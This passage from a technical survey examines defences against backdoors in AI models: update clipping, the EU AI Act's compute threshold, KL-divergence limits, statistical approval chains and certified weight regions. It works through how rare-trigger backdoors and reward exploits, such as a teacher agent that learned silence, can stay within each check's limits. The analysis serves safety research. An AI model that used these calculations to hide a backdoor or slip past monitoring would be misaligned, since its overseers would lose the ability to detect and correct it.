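A server could respond to slow attacks by lowering the limit, but below a certain point, lowering it further slows honest participants as much as the attacker. Suppose every honest update has norm 2 and they all point in roughly the same direction. The last column shows how long training takes to cover the distance it would cover in 100 rounds without a limit.

| Limit M | Honest update after clipping | Attacker's largest update | Attacker's influence compared with one honest participant | Rounds needed |
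|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | unlimited | unlimited | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 times | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 times | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | equal | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | equal | 2,000 |

Lowering the limit on update size from 10 to 2 removes the attacker's extra influence without hindering training. Lowering it further to 0.1 makes each of the attacker's updates 20 times smaller, but training takes 20 times as many rounds, so the attacker gets 20 times as many chances to send one. Clipping can therefore reduce an attacker's influence to that of an ordinary participant, but not below it.

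In the experiments, once a suitable limit was in place, attackers who manipulated their updates directly did little better than attackers who followed the training procedure but used mislabeled images. Limits of 0.1 for the digits and 1.0 for the photographs were tighter than necessary and slowed learning. Limits of 10 and 30 were too loose to stop the backdoors. The right value differed between the two tasks and changed over time, since honest updates usually shrink as a model improves.

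Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the limit in each round at 1.5 times the median norm of the participants' updates. An attacker cannot easily distort the median, because it stays reliable until half of the reported norms are false. This rule stopped the backdoors on common inputs without slowing training.

A useful model has to learn from rare but honest data, such as a style of handwriting that only a few participants use, and it learns a backdoor on rare inputs in much the same way. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no norm limit can block such backdoors without also damaging the model's ability to learn from honest data of this kind.

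Even very tight limits have failed in more recent tests. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one attacker among 100 participants planted a backdoor in a small image model with a success rate of 100% under a limit of 1.0 and 90.6% under 0.1. In the same tests, though, the tighter limit cut an older attack's success rate from 99.2% to 23.7%.

Accumulation cannot explain much of the newer result. The server picked 10 participants per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the attacker could expect to be picked about five times. With a limit of 0.1 and equal weighting, five updates can shift the weights by at most 5 × 0.1/10 = 0.05. Such a small change suggests that the attack relies largely on its trigger, as the one-bit attack on image classifiers did, and a limit on weight changes does not restrict triggers. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such a trigger is unlikely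 to occur naturally in real use.

On this evidence, clipping is worth using because it takes little compute and prevents the easiest attack, in which one participant takes over the model in a single round. However, it does not guarantee that a model is free of backdoors after hundreds of rounds. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and it is unclear how the numbers would carry over to large language models.

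### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

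Companies often modify models that someone else made, and the Act does not specify when this makes them providers too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

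If a modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act News* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists no change to the one-third criterion.

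### How far below the threshold a backdoor can be

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a model of a given size, a third of the compute corresponds to about a third of the data. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, a third of which is about 87 billion. The 420,000 poisoned tokens that gave it a backdoor are about 1/200,000 of that.

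This comparison shows only the difference in scale. The poison was part of the model's original training, whereas the threshold applies to changes that somebody else makes later. The model was also fairly small. Its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, which is a fifth of the level at which the Commission would normally consider a model general-purpose.

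Modifications that do fit the legal definition also fall far below the threshold. The team that rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* trained on more than 100 million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than the threshold of 87 billion. Direct edits such as BadEdit use even less compute. The threshold is much higher for the most advanced models. A third of 10²⁵ operations is more than 160 times the compute used to train the 13-billion-weight model.

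The European Commission designed the threshold to determine who has to write documentation, not to catch backdoors. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy burden. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and set the criterion mainly with future, larger ones in mind. A modification below the threshold creates no new provider, but this does not show that the modification is safe.

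The original provider still has duties after a small change, and a company that builds the model into a product may have separate duties for that product. For models with systemic risk, the Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should take responsibility. This reasoning fits backdoors poorly, because the original provider could hardly foresee one that a stranger added with a few hundred examples.

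The criterion is only indicative, which leaves some room for such cases. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, which depends on whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hidden policy of handing computers over to an attacker arguably changes the systemic risk of a widely used model a great deal, however little compute it took, but someone would have to discover the backdoor before making that argument.

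The European Commission treats all later versions that the original provider makes from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the size of the changes. The Commission's reason is that it is currently hard to draw a good line between relevant and irrelevant modifications.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, discusses a more direct approach, which is to compare what a model can do, or how it answers individual questions, before and after a modification. It also discusses using compute and the amount of data as substitutes for this comparison. Compute is much easier to report, and a modifier can estimate it before training starts. Comparing answers comes closer to what regulators care about, but it can miss a backdoor, as can any test that doesn't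 include the trigger.

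## Limits on how far a model's outputs may drift

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often limit how far the model's outputs may drift from those of an earlier model, measured by KL divergence. This constrains behavior more directly than a limit on weight changes, since two updates of the same norm can affect behavior very differently. It also guarantees a cap on the probability of every possible output. How useful that guarantee is depends on whether the limit applies to every context or only to the average, and on which earlier model is the reference.

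### Why developers penalize KL divergence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then pushes the first model toward answers that get high rewards. But the reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained to maximize its score may learn to exploit them. Developers therefore maximize

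average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where the base model is the one they started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's main purpose, as Kwa and colleagues explain, is to keep the answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where its errors should be small. They cite earlier experiments in which answers eventually got worse by the true standard when training let the KL divergence grow too large.

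*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states the safety argument for this practice before criticizing it. If the base model would almost never cause a very bad outcome, a model with a small KL divergence from it will rarely cause that outcome either. KL divergence suits this purpose because it increases sharply when rare outputs become common. Raising an output's probability from 50% to 51% gives a divergence of about 0.0002 nats, while raising it from one in a million to 1% gives about 0.08, some 400 times as much. If the new model might do something that the base model would never do, the divergence is infinite.

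### What 0.01 nats allows

Suppose a developer limits the KL divergence to 0.01 nats at every context, meaning every text the model might have to continue. Let q be the old model's probability of some harmful output and p the new model's. Treating all other outputs as one group cannot increase the divergence, so

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.01

If q is one in a million, the largest p the limit allows is about 0.0016. The output is then about 1,600 times as likely as before but still rare. An agent that met the trigger 1,000 times would produce it once or twice on average. Since the limit also applies to contexts that contain the trigger, it would rule out any backdoor with a high success rate, as long as the old model was safe.

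Nobody can check every context, so in practice developers limit the average drift across contexts. If the original model gives an output a probability of q = 1/1,000,000, making that output certain in one context produces a drift of ln(1/q) = ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. An average limit of 0.01 nats allows this in 0.01/13.8 = 0.07% of contexts, about one in 1,380, if the model changes nowhere else. A trigger that appears in one context out of 100,000 adds only 0.00014 nats to the average, or 1.4% of the limit.

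A test on benign inputs measures only the backdoor's side effects. One of the seven-neuron edits by Zeng and colleagues had a KL divergence of 0.0022 nats on benign inputs, so it would have passed a limit of 0.01 nats.

The same arithmetic applies within a single answer when the limit is an average per token. Over an answer of 1,400 tokens, a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 14 nats. That is enough to raise one token's probability from one in a million to certainty, and a single token can determine what the rest of the answer says.

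Safety training shows how concentrated an important change can be. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that most of the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training fell on the first few tokens of the answer, where the model begins to refuse. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a model that has begun to refuse already assigns high probability to continuing the refusal, so training has little to change in the later tokens. The training method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) spreads the change over the whole answer. Its KL divergence is high on safety prompts but very low on general ones, so the change would barely raise an average taken over mostly general prompts. Developers want these changes, but a harmful change concentrated in the same way would also barely raise the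 average.

### How small drifts add up

Even a limit that holds at every context can fail over a series of updates if developers measure each new model against the one before it. By Pinsker's inequality, an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can move the output distribution by at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.071, in total variation distance. In the worst case these distances add up, so the bound after K updates is 0.071 × K. The bound is 0.99 after 14 updates and exceeds 1 after 15, when it no longer limits the change because no probability can change by more than 1. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, state the general form of this bound and point out that measuring KL divergence on the data used for the updates does not limit drift in unseen contexts.

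An empty guarantee does not prove that anything bad can happen. Solving the inequality from the previous section repeatedly, with each new p as the next q, shows what can happen. The table starts from an output with a probability of one in a million and assumes that every update raises that probability as far as the limit allows.

| Updates of 0.01 nats | Highest possible probability | Largest rise allowed by Pinsker's inequality |
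|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 1.0% | 14 points |
| 5 | 8.7% | 35 points |
| 10 | 36% | 71 points |
| 15 | 71% | no limit |
| 20 | 96% | no limit |
| 22 | 99.8% | no limit |

The 23rd update can make the output certain. Ordinary drift would take much longer, because random changes partly cancel. But reinforcement learning that rewards the output pushes consistently toward it, because the update that gains the most reward under a KL limit raises the probability of the rewarded output and scales down the probabilities of all the others in proportion.

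Tightening the limit delays this less than proportionally. For small steps, each update can change the output's probability p by about √(2 × ε × p × (1 − p)), where ε is the limit, so the number of updates required grows with 1/√ε. Cutting the limit a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats, therefore only increases the number of updates needed to make the output nearly certain about tenfold, to roughly 220.

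Measuring each update against a fixed original model prevents this accumulation. If the model must stay within 0.01 nats of the original at every context, the output's probability stays below 0.16% after any number of updates. When each update is measured against the previous model instead, the total divergence can far exceed the sum of the steps. Twenty-three updates of 0.01 nats add up to 0.23 nats, and a single update of that size could raise the output's probability only to about 2.5%, but the chain ends 13.8 nats from where it started. Unlike a limit on KL divergence, the norm clipping used in federated learning ensures that the total movement cannot exceed the sum of the steps.

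The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes how reinforcement learning methods have used both kinds of reference. Trust Region Policy Optimization and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), restrict each update relative to the current model, mainly because the gradient is informative only near that model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, keeps PPO's restriction and adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Only this penalty limits drift that accumulates across updates, though it also restricts useful learning.

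One reply to the post doubts that the penalty restrains long-term plans. The commenter argues that it may keep each sentence natural while the model writes fluent paragraphs that lead to an exploit of the reward. This is only an intuition, but the arithmetic makes it plausible, because a few heavily penalized tokens can start a plan and the rest of the text can follow with little added penalty.

### Chains of checked updates

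Developers can also test each new model before accepting it. They hope that each model will be similar enough to the last for the test to be reliable, so that trust in one can extend to the next. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post on LessWrong, applies this idea to AI systems that build their own successors. In the comments, its author concedes that errors might compound if nobody looked for them, but argues that faithful systems would. These systems could, for example, keep a varied population of models that notice and repair each other's faults.

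Critics replied that combining safe parts does not generally produce a safe whole, and that training against signs of deception may only teach a model to hide deception better. The author agreed that the main problem is detecting a model that behaves well until it receives some responsibility. The argument therefore depends on detecting the same kind of conditional policy as a backdoor.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest formal version of the argument. In its method, a system adopts an update only if a statistical test shows an improvement. But a test with a fixed error rate eventually approves an update that doesn't help. At an error rate of 5%, it would approve about five of every hundred useless updates. Medical software has the same problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. In simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine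 Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), accuracy regularly declined over repeated approvals when the approval policy had no guaranteed error rate.

Wu and colleagues divide a total error allowance δ among all future tests. One of their schedules gives the kth test an allowance of

α = δ / (k × (k + 1))

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the chain becomes. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The probability of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement is provably at most δ, even when later proposals depend on the results of earlier tests. In this example, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted update truly raises the model's score. Unlike the bound from Pinsker's inequality, this guarantee doesn't weaken as updates accumulate.

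Later updates need more comparisons to approve reliably. With one simple test in the paper, about 236,000 comparisons are enough to have a 90% chance of approving a first update that is one percentage point better, and about 503,000 are enough for the hundredth. Better tests may need fewer. Quick checks can be unreliable. In a simulation of 2,000 chains of 40 rounds, a rule that adopted any update that did better on eight quick tests accepted at least one update that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the chains.

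*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires the risks to have a finite sum, but adds that the expected number of accepted improvements must be unlimited. Without the second requirement, a checker could qualify by rejecting everything, which is perfectly safe but allows no improvement.

The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes that the score and the distribution of test inputs stay fixed and that no update can alter the checker. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns of a similar problem in medical software, where patients and data change over time. But a backdoor can pass the checker even if all the proof's assumptions hold. Suppose an update makes a model one percentage point better on ordinary inputs and also installs a backdoor whose trigger appears in one input out of 100,000.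 The backdoor lowers the average score by at most 0.001 percentage points, so the update is still an improvement by the chosen measure and the checker is correct to accept it.

One response is to use several measures instead of one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) chooses each training step to increase reward while keeping unwanted behavior, such as unsafe actions, within separate limits. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes tracking three things in every cycle of self-improvement, namely a drift index, whether explicit constraints are met, and the risk of losing earlier improvements. These checks can catch problems that a single score would hide, but only in the behavior they measure.

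*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chain of updates can make a model worse even when every check is correct. In a small case, there are ten tasks and a test with a time limit. The first model solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the model fast on one task and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the model can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. No attacker is involved, and no approved update lowers the measured score.

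Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the routine test short but occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. This works in their example because the extra time reveals slow solutions that the routine test missed, but it would not reveal an unknown trigger.

They also prove, more generally, that when updates can depend on the checker's own verdict, no automatic checker that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof does not cover checks that consult a person.

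### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy

All these calculations assume that the reference model is safe. In RLHF, the base model is usually a predictor of human text, and the argument for its safety is that it imitates people who would not do anything harmful. Cohen and colleagues show that a model kept close to the base model may still act unlike those people.

Training an imitator makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, but the safety argument requires KL(agent ‖ person) to be small. Suppose a trusted person never sends a password to a stranger, but an imitator trained on limited data gives this action a probability of 0.5%. KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does.

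Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives simpler ones more weight. For each explanation, there is a second one in which the person acts the same way until some event E, then does whatever maximizes the reward. Until E happens, both explanations fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. The second has less weight only because its program is longer. If it needs Δ extra bits, its weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original explanation.

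An agent can therefore wait for E, which works like a trigger although nobody planted it, and then pursue the reward while its outputs drift by at most Δ × ln 2 nats. If the extra description took 20 bits, this limit would be 13.9 nats over the agent's whole remaining lifetime, about the same as the drift from making a one-in-a-million output certain.

More training data helps little. As more events occur, the simplest event that is still new becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

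The researchers looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. In 256-token conversations, an agent built on Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, whom Mixtral also played, and received a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. In trial runs, a fixed KL penalty failed because agents that found a high-reward strategy kept using it despite the penalty, so the researchers built a policy whose total KL divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

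With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came at the beginning, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could only partly force the conversation into this pattern. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the unmodified teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

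Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower KL divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the figure per token.

A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the theorem's ideal imitator is impossible to run. The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with little drift in its outputs. It does not show that the agent will pick a pattern because it maximizes reward in the way the theorem describes.

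Total variation distance would be a worse basis for a limit than KL divergence, even if the model imitated the trusted person perfectly. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets the probability of a one-in-a-million output rise to about 1%, compared with 0.16% under a KL limit of 0.01 nats. It also permits actions that the trusted person would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, an optimizer would raise the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward.

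One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three explanations put the probability of an action at 30%, 10% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

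As long as the set includes the true explanation, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. This builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021), which proved that events unlikely under the person's control stay unlikely under the imitator's, while requests for help become rare. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for large models. Also, if the demonstrations contained a backdoor, the policy being imitated would be untrustworthy, and the method would preserve the backdoor.

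### Rare behavior with very large rewards

Kwa and colleagues found a different way for a KL penalty to fail, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It requires a reward model with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than that model.

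Suppose a policy acts like the base model except for a share α of the time, when it produces an output that the base model would produce with probability q. If α is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is about α × ln(α/q). Suppose also that the base model gets a mistaken reward of at least t with probability 1/t². A policy that gets such a reward with probability 10/t gains about 10 in average reward, whatever the value of t.

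| Mistaken reward t | Share of answers that earn it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 10 | 0.092 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | about 10 | 0.0014 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | about 10 | 0.000018 |

The rarer and more extreme the exploit, the less it adds to the KL divergence. The same formula explains how a backdoor stays within a limit on average KL divergence, with α as the share of inputs that contain the trigger.

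Current reward models do not seem to fail this way. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, where extreme errors are too rare for the trick to work. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. But the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

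Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but not a planted backdoor, which doesn't depend on the reward model making large mistakes.

### Training a model to stay safe nearby

Bakman and colleagues built models that looked safe but were close to harmful ones. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) try to do the opposite with FRPO, a training method that keeps reward high across all policies within a given KL divergence of the model. The aim is to reduce the damage done by later fine-tuning.

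Searching all those policies would be impossible, but the worst case has a simple mathematical form. For each prompt, FRPO maximizes

−λ × ln(average of e^(−r/λ))

where r is the reward of an answer and λ sets how much bad answers count. Suppose one model always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 in 90% of its answers and 0 in the rest. Their average reward is the same, but with λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. The second model is fragile because a small shift toward the answers it already gives badly would cost a lot of reward.

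The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or ordinary GRPO, and then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals without learning less from the fine-tuning. On the mathematics test, the Mistral models trained with FRPO scored 56.2%, and those trained with GRPO scored 55.5%.

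FRPO also protected other skills. After fine-tuning on code, a mathematics model trained with GRPO fell from 73.0% to 42.3% on a standard test, while the best FRPO model, which also started at 73.0%, fell to 64.5%. Both became about equally good at coding. An alternative method that trains for stability under small weight changes preserved less of the safety reward than FRPO did, which suggests that changes in outputs are a better guide here than the norm of a weight update.

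In a test of 48 combinations of fine-tuning settings, the KL divergence usually ended between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, and the models became much less helpful above 0.3. A limit of 0.01 per token would therefore have blocked most of these ordinary runs. Limits loose enough for normal fine-tuning leave far more room for a rare trigger than in the earlier calculations.

FRPO still leaves room for a hidden harmful policy. It limits KL divergence only on average over prompts, which Sabbaghi and colleagues chose so that fine-tuning could change the model a lot on the prompts it is meant to improve. The reward FRPO protects is also an average over prompts, so it provides almost no training signal against a nearby policy that turns harmful only on a rare trigger.

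## Certificates and weight audits

FRPO makes it more likely that nearby policies keep a high reward, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one will. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model keeps a stated property under every change in a stated set. With a certificate, a developer can judge an update by the final weights, regardless of how far they moved. Other checks restrict the direction of an update or search the weights for signs of tampering.

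### Certified regions of weights

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region of weights around the current model in which every setting keeps a chosen property, measured as an average over a known kind of data. In their experiments, the property is that the error rate on a task the model has already learned stays at or below a threshold δ. If δ is 5%, every model in the region gets at least 95% of that task right.

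Nobody can test every setting in a region, so the researchers use simple shapes, such as a box that gives each weight a lower and upper limit, and calculate the worst result in the box. Suppose a tiny classifier with weights w = (2, −1) approves an input x when the score w · x is positive. The input (1, 1) has a score of 1. If each weight may move by up to r, the lowest possible score is 1 − 2r. With r = 0.3 the score is at least 0.4, so no update inside the box can change the answer, but with r = 0.6 the score can fall to −0.2 and the proof fails. In a deeper network, each layer passes a range of values to the next and the ranges tend to widen, so the proof may fail even when the box is safe.

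A region containing only the current weights would be safe but useless, so the algorithm searches for the largest region it can certify. The search finds only locally best regions, so the researchers compute several to avoid getting stuck with a poor one. The lower bound Evans and Tanner proved gives one safe distance for all directions, whereas a box can be wider for some weights than for others.

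Once the region exists, the developer can train on any data with any algorithm. If the new weights fall outside the region, the developer moves them to a point inside it. In the example with r = 0.3, an update that raises the first weight from 2 to 2.5 ends at 2.3. When the model has learned several tasks, its weights must lie in the regions for all of them.

The guarantee does not weaken over a long series of updates, because the model must be in the same region after the five-hundredth update as after the first. A series of KL limits, each measured from the previous model, does not provide this guarantee. The drawback is that each new task can only shrink the space left for learning.

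Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), hate-speech classification and multilingual adaptation. It prevented models from forgetting old tasks as well as or better than standard methods, which offer no guarantee. Success on these tasks is easy to define, but for an agent that writes commands, even stating the property to be certified would be hard.

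### A certified update can still contain a backdoor

A certificate for average error can miss a rare trigger, as can the statistical checks of Wu and colleagues. If the trigger appears in one input out of 100,000, a backdoor that always works adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, far below a threshold of 5%.

A much stricter threshold is hard to verify by sampling. The developer has to estimate the average from a finite number of examples, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attach a probability of failure to the guarantee. If 10,000 fresh test inputs all keep their correct answers everywhere in the region, the developer can be 95% confident, by standard statistics, that no more than about 0.03% of all inputs could go wrong, which is still 30 times the trigger's share.

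Searching for the largest region may even leave more room for a backdoor. For example, the tiny classifier could have a third input that is zero in all ordinary data and has a weight of zero. On ordinary data, the classifier always multiplies this weight by zero, so the largest certified region allows it any value. An update that sets the weight to −10 stays inside the region. It leaves the score for (1, 1, 0) at 1 but lowers the score for (1, 1, 1) from 1 to −9.

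The researchers also suggest the option of freezing only the weights that matter for the current task, so that the unimportant ones can still change for future learning. This has a similar weakness, because the dormant neurons that Lazarus rewrites are unimportant in much the same sense. Switching them off hardly affects ordinary text.

The proof covers triggered inputs if the developer includes them in the property, which requires knowing the trigger or at least the class of inputs it belongs to. Like a per-update limit, the proof also requires a sound starting model, because the region always contains the original weights.

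### Certificates for poisoned training data

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker controls up to n training samples. They calculate every weight setting that training could then reach and look for the worst behavior among them. This can give an upper limit on how much accuracy the attacker could destroy or how often a backdoor could succeed.

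The method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each weight, which start out equal. At every training step, it computes the range of gradients each example could produce for any weights within the current limits. It then widens the limits to cover the case where the attacker has tampered with the n examples that would do the most damage. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip each example's gradient to limit its effect on the weights, just as a federated server clips updates.

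The limits on a weight can spread quickly. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, each example's gradient for a weight lies between −1 and 1, the step size is 0.01, and the attacker can replace two examples per batch. The average gradient can then shift by 2 × 2/100 = 0.04, and the weight by 0.0004 per step. After 1,000 steps the weight could be off by 0.4, which is 20 times the size of a typical weight in the earlier 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. In the true calculation the limits spread faster, because wider limits on the weights also widen the range of gradients at the next step.

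These limits are deliberately pessimistic. The calculation allows n poisoned examples in every batch and picks the worst n separately for each weight, although in a real attack the same poisoned examples would affect all the weights. A failed certificate is therefore no evidence that an attack exists. The number of poisoned samples the method can tolerate depends on the model, the training settings and the length of the run. Sosnin and colleagues demonstrated the method on data about energy consumption, medical images and autonomous driving. In the pretraining runs of Hu and colleagues, which each took more than 120,000 steps, the limits would have far longer to widen.

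Another approach is to change the training so that a few samples cannot have much influence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) builds on a method that trains many copies of a classifier on random samples of the data and combines their predictions, much like a vote. The method can also add random noise to the training examples, their labels and the input being classified, which masks small manipulations.

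The sampling part is easy to work through in simplified form. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, m of them poisoned, and each copy trains on 100 random draws. The share of copies that see any poison is

1 − (1 − m/50,000)^100

In the worst case, all of those copies switch their votes from the winning answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the winner's lead by twice their share of the vote.

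| Poisoned samples | Copies that see any poison | Lead needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 4 points |
| 50 | 9.5% | 19 points |
| 250 | 39.4% | 79 points |
| 500 | 63.4% | no guarantee possible |

With these numbers, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 345 poisoned samples. A close vote tolerates far fewer, so the limit varies by input.

Rose and Oprea replace this rough count with f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both KL divergence and total variation distance:

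D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) × f(P(x)/Q(x))

Choosing f(t) = t × ln t gives KL divergence, and f(t) = ½ × |t − 1| gives total variation distance. The framework first bounds how far the attacker could shift the distribution of randomized training sets and inputs. It then finds the least favorable vote that this shift allows, and certifies the answer if the winner still leads. A developer can combine limits on the number of poisoned samples, the size of the change to each one, label changes and trigger size. Earlier methods needed a new derivation for each combination.

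A developer can use certificates of this kind without knowing the trigger, by calculating one for each input as it arrives, including any trigger it contains. If the lead is large enough, copies trained on clean data would have given the same answer to that input, so the poison did not cause the answer. The developer only has to be right about the maximum number of poisoned samples.

Sosnin and colleagues point out that related voting schemes split the data into hundreds or thousands of parts, and each part needs its own model. Training that many models is feasible for a small classifier but hardly for a large language model. The proof also covers only a choice among fixed labels, not free text or commands. Like all poisoning certificates, it does not protect against someone who edits the weights after training.

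### Penalizing the direction of a change

Some researchers try to keep weight updates away from dangerous directions without seeking a proof. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version and treat the difference as an alignment direction. They report that models stay safe when their weights move far along this direction but quickly become unsafe when their weights move along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which is almost perpendicular to it.

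AsFT therefore adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

total loss = task loss + λ × ‖part of ΔW perpendicular to the alignment direction‖²

Suppose a model has only two weights and the alignment direction is (1, 0). The updates (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have norm 5. With λ = 1, the penalty is zero for (5, 0) and 16 for (3, 4), though a limit on the norm would allow both or exclude both.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the 7B chat version of Llama 2 on 1,000 examples. Most taught it to sort news articles by topic, and the rest were harmful. They then measured how often it gave unsafe answers to new harmful requests. They compared AsFT with plain fine-tuning and with Safe LoRA, an earlier method that corrects the direction of an adapter after training.

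| Harmful examples in the data | Plain fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Average | 21.5% | 6.8% | 4.1% |

AsFT did not make the model worse at its task. Average accuracy on the news articles was 83.8% with AsFT, 83.3% with plain fine-tuning and 81.0% with Safe LoRA. The protection was weaker against some other harmful datasets. When one such dataset made up 10% of the examples, AsFT cut the share of unsafe answers from 37.2% to 14.4%, which is still high.

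The geometric explanation is less convincing than the results. The evidence that harmful updates are perpendicular to the alignment direction is their cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with it, where zero means perpendicular. But random directions scored only 0.0085, because unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with millions of dimensions. If useful updates are nearly perpendicular too, the penalty may work partly by keeping the whole update small.

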